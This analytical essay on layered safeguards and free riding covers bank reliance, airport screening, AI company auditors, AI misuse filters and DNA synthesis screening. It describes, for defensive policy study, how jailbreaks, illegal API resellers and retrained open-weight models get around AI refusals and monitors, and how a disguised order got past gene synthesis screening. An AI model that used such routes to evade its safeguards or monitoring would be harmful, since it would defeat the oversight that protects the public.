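The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards on money laundering. Its Recommendation 17 lets countries permit banks to rely on another firm for customer checks. The bank must obtain the customer's details immediately and make sure it can get copies of the documents on request. It must also satisfy itself that the other firm is supervised and has proper procedures, and consider the risks of the country where the firm is based. The bank keeps final responsibility for the check and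 can't use this rule to hand over ongoing monitoring of the customer.

Relying on another firm's customer checks doesn't give the bank an independent double-check. If the stockbroker misses 10% of false identities, the bank accepts the same 10%. Leaving responsibility with the bank is meant to discourage free riding, because a bank that saves money by relying on a careless firm can still face a penalty.

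American rules on verifying customers' identities are more lenient. When regulators introduced them in 2003, they said they would not hold a bank responsible for another firm's failure to check customers properly if the bank had reasonably relied on that firm and had the required contract and yearly certifications. This gives banks a stronger reason to collect certifications than to find out whether the other firm's checks are any good.

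Banks don't always meet the conditions for reliance. In 2011 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's regulator, reviewed how British banks handled customers with a high risk of money laundering. It found that some banks relied on introductions from overseas parts of their own group. In some cases the overseas standards were lower than Britain's, and in others the law prevented the British bank from seeing the customer's documents. The British banks may have trusted the earlier checks too much because they came from the same group.

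The Danske Bank case shows what can happen when the other firm lies. It concerned correspondent banking, in which one bank makes payments for another bank's customers. FATF covers this in a separate recommendation, but the paying bank still depends heavily on the other bank's knowledge of those customers. Danske's branch in Estonia served many customers from Russia and other countries, and used American banks to make their dollar payments. About $160 billion passed through the American banks for these foreign customers. When Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud in December 2022, the US Department of Justice said that Danske had misled those banks about its customers and controls.

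The paying banks shared some of the blame. In 2020, New York's financial regulator fined Deutsche Bank $150 million for failures that included poor monitoring of its business with Danske's Estonian branch. The fine also covered the bank's dealings with Jeffrey Epstein and another foreign bank, so it's impossible to say how much was for Danske. It came five years after Deutsche Bank had ended its business with the branch. A penalty that arrives so late, and only after a scandal, may not worry the managers who are deciding how carefully to check. The case is a record of one failure, so it can't show how often relying on another bank's checks fails.

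### Planting errors to measure misses

Repeating a fifth of the readings worked in Gujarat partly because violations were so common. The same approach would reveal much less about a bank's customer checks. If ten of a bank's 10,000 new customers are money launderers, the repeated checks would include only two of them on average, which is far too few to estimate a miss rate, even if the second checker never makes a mistake.

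Testers can get around this by planting errors. Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. The screener doesn't know which bags will have one. Screeners who flag the bag see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who don't see a message that they missed it. The computer records the results, so managers can estimate each screener's miss rate without waiting for a real weapon.

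Estimating a screener's miss rate accurately takes quite a lot of planted images. If a screener misses 20 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 13% to 29%. The images also have to be varied and realistic, because screeners who learn to recognise them will score better than they would on real threats.

These messages tell screeners about threats they caught or missed, rather than giving feedback after every item, which teaches people to expect no threat when threats are rare.

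It is less clear how much planted images improve detection. The most direct evidence supports using them to measure whether training works. In 2007, Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues in Zurich used them to track screeners at work, and found that detection improved with computer training that adapted to each person's weaknesses. The laboratory evidence on planted targets, described earlier, is mixed.

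Planted images also test only the person looking at the screen, so a good score doesn't show that the whole checkpoint works. A passenger can carry a weapon on the body or get one past a careless bag search. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Seventy attempts by people who know the system's weaknesses can't establish the miss rate for ordinary smugglers, but they can reveal failures that tests of a single step would not.

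### The outside auditors of AI companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of its text. Each company is to set up controls on its most advanced models, covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. An internal team is to make sure the controls work, and the company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether they do. An independent board committee receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

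According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has since agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The table compares these commitments with the two systems in Gujarat.

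| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | AI companies' commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | Not specified, but the company does the hiring |
| Who rechecks the auditor's work | Nobody routinely | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody specified |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No | Yes, from the second year | Not specified |
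| Who must receive the report | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |

The AI companies' commitments on choosing, paying and rechecking auditors are much closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. They are weaker than the old system in one respect, because Gujarat's auditors had to send their reports to a regulator that could close the factory. The AI agreement creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. A board committee may well take a bad report seriously, but its members are responsible for the company the auditor is criticising.

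The internal team and the outside auditor also both have to judge whether the controls are working as intended. If the auditor begins with the internal team's findings, the audit becomes a primed double-check. The four commitments don't require the auditor to reach a view before seeing those findings.

AI auditors may not falsify results as Gujarat's did. Some may care a great deal about their reputation, which auditing a famous company badly could ruin. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in markets with only a few large auditors, but they add that recent American history suggests it isn't enough without regulators watching, even in very concentrated markets. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor, so the AI companies' arrangement is normal.

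Copying the Gujarat system exactly would be difficult. Measuring chimney fumes takes a day and follows a standard method, while an AI auditor may need months to understand a company's models and controls. If the auditor changed every year, each one would spend much of that year learning. For complex work such as financial audits, the researchers suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

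Some evaluators had asked for stronger protections before the companies signed the agreement. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern and that have no other significant business with those companies. The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish and to be paid the same whatever they find. They also want each company to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them disagree publicly.

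These conditions would help, but banning payment for particular findings doesn't remove the incentive that did so much damage in Gujarat. An auditor whose fee is fixed may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again next year. Several evaluators could expose a lenient one if their work overlaps, but not if one examines only biological risks and another only cyberattacks.

In *Schellman CEO* (2026), a commentary in *Fortune*, Avani Desai raises the remaining problem of who audits the AI auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. But the Gujarat experiment also suggests that this is the right question. A second organisation could repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests without warning. If serious faults are too rare for that to reveal much, it could switch off a control in a test copy of a company's system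 and see whether the auditor notices. The deadlines the White House published in December include no checks of this kind.

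## Safeguards against AI misuse and the organisations that run them

An auditor hired by an AI company examines that company's controls, but someone who wants to misuse AI may have to get past several organisations. Suppose a person with some training in biology wants to make a known, dangerous virus and hopes an AI model will make up for what they don't know. They might reach the model through an app that a small firm built and runs on a cloud company's computers. If the model helps, they still need the virus's DNA, which they may try to order from a gene synthesis company.

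Four kinds of safeguard operator could therefore stop the project. The details differ from company to company, but the usual division of work is roughly this:

| Operator | What it checks | What it usually can't see | How it might learn of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Requests, answers and accounts | What the user does with an answer | Paid testers, investigations of suspicious accounts |
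| Cloud host or reseller | Its customers and, on some services, their requests | Who is using a customer's app | A complaint from the developer or the police |
| Application builder | Its own users and what they do in the app | The same people's activity elsewhere | A warning from the host or the developer |
| Gene synthesis company | The DNA sequence and the customer | Conversations with an AI model, orders from competitors | Covert tests, a call from the police |

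If all four miss the project, the public bears nearly all of the loss. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's rules for developing and releasing powerful models, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A gene synthesis company or an app builder could pay only a tiny fraction of that. It might lose customers or face lawsuits, but only if somebody traced the virus back to it. As in the volunteer's dilemma, an operator with so little of its own at stake may not find even a cheap check worthwhile.

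### The AI developer

The developer usually has more safeguards than any other organisation involved. OpenAI's framework lists three claims the company might make to show that malicious users won't cause severe harm with a model. The first is that the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. The second is that if the model does help, automated monitors and staff will catch the user before the harm becomes unacceptable. The third is that only trustworthy people have access to the model.

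Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes similar protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The protections include classifier guards, which are separate AI programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Trusted users can get exemptions from these guards, and outsiders can earn rewards for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic plans to keep the protections at least as strong as they are now, whatever its rivals do, but says it can't guarantee they will stop attackers who keep adapting.

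Safeguards inside one company may depend on each other more than they appear to. If staff review only the accounts that an automated filter has flagged, they can correct its false alarms but never see the misuse it missed. When several layers use the same AI model, wording that gets past one is more likely to get past the others. Reviewing a whole account can catch misuse that checks on single questions miss, since fifty questions may look suspicious together even if each seems innocent alone.

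Monitoring can also use a lot of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI introduced the monitoring as its Astra model approached the company's most serious threshold for cyberattack ability.

Developers rarely find out when their safeguards miss real misuse. If the model answers a dangerous question and the user closes the window, the record looks like any other unflagged conversation. Developers therefore attack their own safeguards, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. It compared an automated system with the reward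 programmes it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026, and announced in October that it had met the goal.

This is a demanding standard, because hundreds of people had taken part in the programme. However, Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met. Jailbreak hunts also measure how hard a filter is to beat, not the share of real attempts that get through. A filter with one weakness may stop nearly everyone or almost nobody, depending on how many people know about the weakness.

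### Cloud hosts, application builders and resellers

Many people who use a model never deal with its developer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, distinguishes inference providers, which host and run models, from deployers, which offer models or apps to the public. OpenAI wants governments to require both, along with developers and users, to secure the systems they control. The proposals concern cybersecurity and have no legal force. For now, a host's duty to watch for misuse comes largely from its contracts and its own policies.

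When a company hosts another developer's model, its monitoring sometimes replaces the developer's instead of adding to it. In 2025, Amazon said in its documentation for Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, that those companies could not see customers' prompts or the models' answers. Amazon ran its own automated checks for abuse. The refusals that a developer had trained into its model still worked, but the developer's staff couldn't review customers' accounts. Counting both companies' monitoring on such a service would overestimate the protection.

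Hosts can also leave some of the monitoring to their customers. At that time Microsoft let approved Azure customers opt out of having Microsoft staff review their prompts for abuse, which helps companies that handle confidential data. Such a customer may be the only organisation able to read its users' prompts.

The application builder knows what its app is for, but the developer and the host may not. A firm that sells a homework app can block everything except schoolwork, and it may know which school each user attends. But it may have no staff who would recognise a dangerous question about viruses. It also has reason to assume that the model will refuse such questions, since the developer advertises its safeguards and the firm has already paid for the model.

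Resellers buy access to a model and sell it on, with or without the developer's permission. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted cyberattacks had increased since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency linked this partly to hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which software sends requests to a model. When an illegal reseller passes on a request, the developer sees the reseller's account instead of the person who made the request, and that account may carry requests from many people. The developer's refusals and filters still apply, but reviewing the account reveals much less.

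The NCSC's finding concerns cyberattacks, and the agency said that the tools gave attackers no new capability. The finding shows that people do get access through resellers, but not how many do, or whether anyone has used a reseller for a biological project. It is also not evidence that one operator relaxed its checks because it trusted another, since a reseller that breaks the developer's rules to make money probably never intended to check anybody.

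The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, but gene synthesis companies are not members.

### Models that anyone can download

A person can avoid most of these operators by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can run it privately, with no account to review, no host watching for abuse and no filter that the user can't switch off. The model may still refuse dangerous requests, but users can change its behaviour with further training.

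Under OpenAI's framework, releasing a model's weights may require a new assessment. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the framework also calls for testing what the model can do after further training. These steps help OpenAI decide whether to release a model, but OpenAI can't recall a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

Suppose an AI developer, an application builder and a gene synthesis company provide layered safeguards, that each misses 10% of misuse attempts, and that their misses are independent. Together they miss 0.1%. Someone who uses an open-weight model is screened only by the gene synthesis company, which misses 10%. If one misuser in 20 takes this route, the overall miss rate rises to about 0.6%, six times the original figure. Even if the developer's filters were perfect, the overall rate would still be 0.5%.

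The example assumes that the open-weight model is as useful to the misuser as the safeguarded one. If it is much weaker, the misuser may still fail. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so this protection lasts only until open-weight models reach the ability that made the closed model dangerous.

### The gene synthesis company

A gene synthesis company may be the first organisation to encounter the project in physical form. It can compare the ordered DNA sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want it. These checks apply whether or not an AI model was involved, so they also cover people who learned what they needed from a textbook. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have long screened orders voluntarily and handle an estimated 80% of the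 world's DNA synthesis.

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested how well such checks work. Esvelt (2024), the biologist who led the work, testified to the US Senate that the team, with the FBI's approval, had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. The virus killed more than 50 million people. According to Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026), two graduate students placed the orders, and the companies did not know it was a test.

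Thirty-six of the 38 companies shipped the fragments. Together they supplied enough to make the virus three times over. Only one company detected a possible hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. The team also obtained the genetic material for ricin, a poison, according to an account published by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC).

The orders contained several warning signs. The buyer used a pseudonym and had no connection with influenza research. The organisation named on the orders did no laboratory experiments, and the delivery address had no laboratory. The researchers had also lightly disguised what they were ordering, so the test measured how companies handle the most important case, a customer who is trying to deceive them.

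Of the 38 companies tested, 36 shipped the fragments, a miss rate of about 95% (95% confidence interval roughly 82% to 99%). Members of the industry consortium did no visibly better than other companies, with 12 of the 13 members tested shipping the fragments, compared with 24 of the 25 non-members. The test included too few members to detect a modest advantage, but it shows that members did not reliably stop such orders in 2023.

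Still, all the orders came from one buyer with one story, at one time, so the 95% is the miss rate for this deception and not for misuse in general. Companies might have caught a clumsier attempt. The test is better evidence that misses are correlated across companies, because the same deception worked on almost all of them. A customer refused by one company could probably have bought from another.

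The companies have a partial defence because each saw only its own order and had no way of knowing what the others had supplied. Someone would also have to turn the fragments into a working virus, although Esvelt told the Senate that thousands of people have the skill to do that. He acknowledged that the 1918 virus might not cause a pandemic today, but thought it unwise to take the chance.

Large gene synthesis companies have since supported stricter rules. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter from June, calls for a law requiring companies to screen orders. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to want such a law, because careful screening adds costs that careless competitors avoid.

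There is little public evidence on whether checks have improved since 2023. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* reports that in 2025 a company shipped a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome to the authors' shared office without asking any questions. This shows that at least one company was still willing to send such material to an office unquestioned. It can't show how often companies miss dangerous orders, because it was a single order and a short fragment may be harmless by itself.

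### Screening rules in the US, the UK and the EU

The White House published a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. It replaces a 2024 framework that required federally funded life sciences researchers to buy from suppliers that followed the government's screening rules. Suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats, explains the changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

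Under the new policy, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen orders above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The policy also requires new benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, to refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

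NIST will also test both the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. These tests, like the rechecks that pollution auditors faced under Gujarat's new system, should reveal misses that a supplier would never discover by itself. They need to cover customer checks as well as sequence checks, since both the customer and the sequences in the MIT orders should have raised doubts.

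The policy punishes failure to comply whether or not harm follows. Violators can lose their federal funding at once and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The earlier calculations suggest this is the right kind of penalty, because it doesn't depend on a dangerous order getting past every other layer. But the penalty falls mainly on those who receive federal money, so a supplier with only private customers has little reason to join the scheme.

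The duties take effect in stages and reach full force in October 2027, so most of the new protection is not yet in place. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays the views of three American researchers. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would have enough money to do so much so quickly. Esvelt welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States and doesn't require owners of existing benchtop machines to replace them.

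NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, and every certified supplier will have to use software that meets its standards. A shared standard should help the weakest suppliers most, but if a dangerous sequence is missing from the list, every supplier may miss it. Having each supplier check its customers offers some protection, because a customer check doesn't depend on recognising the sequence.

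Congress could extend the rules to private customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would make screening mandatory for every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, and would require audits and adversarial tests. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, one from each chamber, and pass the result early in its next term.

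Britain and the EU have moved more slowly towards binding rules. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states to become law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may spread screening abroad anyway, because foreign companies will want to keep selling to American customers. That incentive would be strongest for large exporters, and companies that don't need American customers wouldn't have it.

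The number of companies that screen matters because a misuser needs only one willing supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity projects, propose that by 2030 more than 80% of providers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy to stop a misuser from working out which providers might let an order through.

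Suppose 80% of companies screen orders and each of those catches 90% of dangerous ones. A misuser who picks a company at random then succeeds 28% of the time: 20% from companies that don't screen and 8% from misses by those that do. A misuser who knows which companies don't screen succeeds every time. Keeping secret which companies screen therefore helps a lot in this example, but it is hard to combine with certification, because universities have to know which suppliers they are allowed to use.

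Reporting makes repeated attempts riskier. If the misuser in the example approaches three companies at random, there is about a 98% chance that at least one will catch the order. Under the voluntary system, that company might have refused the sale without reporting it. The new American policy requires verified screening software to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, so one company's refusal could start an investigation into the customer's other orders.

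### What companies have written about relying on others

OpenAI's framework allows it to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

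The reasoning is the same as in Varian's weakest-link case. If a misuser can get the same help from a careless developer, strict filters at OpenAI may inconvenience honest biologists without preventing much harm. But the condition that OpenAI remain more protective than its rival is weak. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could in principle weaken its own greatly and still meet that condition. The main limit would then be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had been met.

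When OpenAI decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, an internal group of senior staff also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose and any public evidence of how those companies safeguard their models.

This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. But Constantin had reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

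Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the necessary protections in place in time. A new version in February 2026 separated what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it has promised to stay in line with them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

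Anthropic argues that if it paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen. Its plans for protection against biological weapons don't depend on what rivals do, so the change matters more for how it would handle future models than for the filters that the person in the example would encounter today.

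The OpenAI and Anthropic policies describe the opposite of free riding. Both companies worry that their own spending will achieve less because others spend too little. The two problems need different remedies. Learning that other operators have become more careful would encourage a free rider to do less, but it should make Anthropic willing to do more.

Reliance on a later barrier would be closer to free riding, and the clearest written example concerns nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework does not include nuclear risks in its most closely tracked categories. To explain why, OpenAI cites physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, and legal controls on information and equipment. Other organisations maintain many of these barriers. OpenAI also says that it can't fully study nuclear risks without classified information, and that it still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests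 about nuclear weapons and tests whether they do. The passage shows that barriers elsewhere influenced how OpenAI ranked the risk, but it is not evidence that OpenAI weakened a safeguard.

OpenAI's three claims about malicious users and biological weapons all concern its own safeguards: refusals, monitoring and control over access. None relies on a gene synthesis company to stop the project. When OpenAI describes the most dangerous biological abilities, it stresses that society has few safeguards against a new biological weapon. Anthropic's chief executive likewise writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. These statements are some evidence against the idea that AI developers openly count on later layers of safeguards, although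 it is easy for a company to accept responsibility in public.

Other cases of reliance are only inferred. The chief executives who signed the June letter want gene synthesis companies to check more carefully, which a sceptic could see as an attempt to move the burden to another industry. A more generous reading is that they don't trust their own filters to stop everybody and want another barrier behind them. The letter fits both readings, and telling them apart would require knowing whether the developers' spending on biological safeguards fell, or grew more slowly, once screening improved.

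There is a stronger case that application builders rely on the model developer's safeguards, but it is based on their incentives rather than anything they have written. They lack expertise in biology, they pay for a model that comes with safeguards, and they would bear little of the loss from misuse. A gene synthesis company has less reason to rely on an AI developer, because many of its customers may never have discussed their order with a model. It might more easily rely on its competitors, by assuming that a customer with a long record of purchases elsewhere must be legitimate. The MIT test recorded what the 36 companies shipped but not their reasons, so it can't show whether any of them thought this way.

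## What the cases share, and how far they apply to AI misuse safeguards

Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether a developer sets its filters more loosely because a gene synthesis company will check orders later. The evidence would be in budgets, staffing plans and filter settings, which companies rarely publish. Until somebody measures this directly, the best guide is how people have behaved when they shared other checking tasks. The table compares those cases with layered AI safeguards. It leaves out guards at nuclear sites because the argument about them rests on calculations and simulations.

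| Case | Does the second checker see the first verdict? | Can others tell who missed an error? | Do checkers learn of their misses? | What a check costs the checker | Did the second check help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses on Sydney wards | Usually | Partly, as two nurses share responsibility | Rarely | About 6 minutes | No clear benefit from mandatory checks |
| Nurses in the 2026 simulation | No | Yes, the researchers could | Unknown | About 5 minutes per set of drugs | Yes, for experienced nurses |
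| Airline pilots | Yes, they watch each other | Yes, in principle | Mostly when the aircraft visibly goes wrong | Attention, and the awkwardness of correcting a colleague | Caught about 11% of deviations, with no comparison to one pilot |
| Berlin simulations, team result only | No | No | No | Time for other jobs | Little or not at all |
| Berlin simulation, individual feedback | No | Yes | Yes, afterwards | Time for other jobs | Yes |
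| Black Hawk shootdown | Yes, the wingman heard it | Unclear, even to the crew | Too late | Another pass over the helicopters | No, on that flight |
| Gujarat audits with rechecks | Unknown | Yes | Yes, from the second year | About 40,000 rupees, which the fee covered | Yes, alongside three other changes |
| Banks relying on another firm | Yes, they adopt it | Yes, the bank stays responsible | Often years later | Staff time and perhaps a customer | There is no second check |
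| Layered AI safeguards | Seldom | Only if somebody traces the misuse | Seldom | Computing, staff and lost customers | Nobody has measured it |

Second checks worked best where people checked without hearing anyone else's verdict and expected someone to review their individual performance. The Berlin experiments are the best evidence that expecting individual feedback matters.

The pattern has exceptions. Voluntary double-checks in Sydney were associated with fewer errors, even though nearly all the checks were primed. The cases in the table are also too few and too different from one another to prove which conditions matter, though they can suggest it. AI safeguards are a mixed case, because operators seldom see each other's verdicts, which is favourable, but also seldom find out what they missed, which is unfavourable.

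### Published claims about multiplied protection

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts from many countries, says that current methods of managing AI risks have flaws but that layering them "can offer much stronger protection". It recommends layers of independent safeguards, including controls on laboratory materials. It compares these layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together prevent many infections although none always works. The comparison is only partly apt because a misuser, unlike a virus, may well look for gaps in the safeguards, such as a supplier that doesn't screen.

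That report does not quantify the combined protection, but other works use the multiplication rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes ways to keep AI agents from breaking the law, states the rule and its condition that the safeguards fail independently. Its design spreads the safeguards across different mechanisms, AI models and organisations.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a person and an AI assistant both looking for hazards. If the person finds 80% of them and the assistant 70%, and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 6%. The paper describes the AI's errors as entirely different in kind from a person's, which seems optimistic. In the mammogram study, radiologists missed most of the cancers that a first reader had missed, including when that reader was an AI system.

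How well layered safeguards work depends heavily on how much the layers' misses overlap. *CivicShield* (2026) describes a seven-layer design for protecting government chatbots. In its calculations, 0.8% of attacks get past the layers if the correlation between their misses is 0.3, and 8.2% do if it is 0.7. The paper's reason for expecting little overlap is that the layers draw on ideas from five fields, including aviation safety and computational biology. But two layers with very different origins can still miss the same request if nothing in its wording looks suspicious.

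### How much the misses of AI safeguards overlap

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, state the objection most starkly. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail once in 10 billion times. If they always fail together, the figure is 10%, and nine of the ten add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and judged that the cheapest ones share almost all their weaknesses. Their comparison was theoretical and covered safeguards inside one AI system, so it is weak evidence about how often separate companies miss the same cases.

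*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much automated checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database, overlap in what they miss. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. They did so 5.2% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Neither judge had any information that the other existed, so neither could have relied on it. Overlap alone therefore produced a shortfall like the one in the nurses' trial.

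The rule worked much better when Yang combined one judge with a fixed list of pattern-matching rules, with a prediction of 1.4% and a result of 1.3%. Choosing a different method can evidently make misses more independent, as it can for human checkers. But the developers had already patched those rules using many of the test cases, and the rules missed 53% of cases from outside the project. Also, nobody in the test was trying to get around the checks.

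Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did include attackers who adapted to the safeguards. They placed seven safeguards around small, older AI models and measured each one separately. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, more attacks got past the combined safeguards than the separate measurements predicted. They also point out that a second safeguard still helps if it blocks anything the first lets through, however strongly the two are correlated.

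Safeguards run by different companies may still miss the same misuse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of twelve AI models that wrote software. Combining five of them by majority vote achieved less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. The paper also cites research finding that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If an AI developer, a cloud host and a gene synthesis company all use leading models to screen requests, their filters' misses could therefore overlap more in future.

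*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) allows for overlap between layers by multiplying the chance that a danger gets past one layer by the chance that it gets past the next, given that it has already passed the first. Yang's first judge had a miss rate of 10.5%, and the second judge missed about 49% of the actions that the first had missed, which gives the observed joint miss rate of 5.2%. Nobody has an equivalent of the 49% figure for AI misuse. A gene synthesis company would have to know how often it misses people who have already got past an AI developer's filters, and neither company can identify those people.

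### The argument that reliance weakens the layers

The other worry from the earlier cases is reduced effort. Applied to AI misuse, the argument goes like this:

1. Safeguard operators know that other organisations run other layers.
2. Knowing this leads them to check less carefully or accept lower standards.
3. Nobody notices the change.
4. Multiplying the layers' miss rates therefore overstates the protection they give.

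There is good evidence that operators know about each other. Application builders know about the safeguards in the models they buy, and the heads of four large AI developers signed the June letter on DNA screening. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts agreed on the value of layered defences that include AI safeguards and DNA screening.

However, an operator may know that another layer exists without knowing how well it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers, cloud providers and the platforms that host models share only limited information about risks. In Lijo's test, an AI checker let more mistakes through when it was told an error rate that was too low, so a poorly informed operator may rely too much on another layer.

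### Whether operators would relax

There is far less evidence that AI operators relax because of other layers. A filter applies the same settings to every request, whatever other companies do. But people decide how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it, how much to spend on monitoring, and how many staff review flagged accounts. If they cut back because others are spending, that would be closer to the free riding in Varian's model than to the loafing in the Berlin experiments.

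Extra layers could also inconvenience honest users, which could lead operators to loosen their filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their safeguards one at a time and estimated from the results that the combination would refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. The fastest way for a company to satisfy biologists who complain is to loosen its own filter, and its managers may worry less about doing so if they know that somebody will screen the DNA. This effect is plausible, but nobody has shown that it has happened at any company.

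Operators of AI safeguards seldom see each other's verdicts, so they mostly avoid the priming that affected many nurses' checks. A gene synthesis company, for example, doesn't know whether an AI model answered or refused its customer's questions, so its check resembles a blinded one. The application builder is an exception because it can see when the model has answered. People may still rely on another checker when they can't see its verdict, as the early-career nurses in the 2026 trial did.

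AI companies have reasons to stay careful that the students in Berlin lacked. If journalists find that a famous company's model helped someone make a weapon, customers and courts will know whom to blame. The law is beginning to add to this pressure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents, and a European code of practice covers the reporting of serious incidents.

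Liability and reputation could have the effect that individual feedback had in the laboratory, but only when somebody can trace the misuse. They should affect a well-known developer more than a small application builder, and an illegal reseller hardly at all. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns of AI systems "diffusing accountability across actors and layers", which is close to diffusion of responsibility, but this warning doesn't establish how much less carefully anyone checks.

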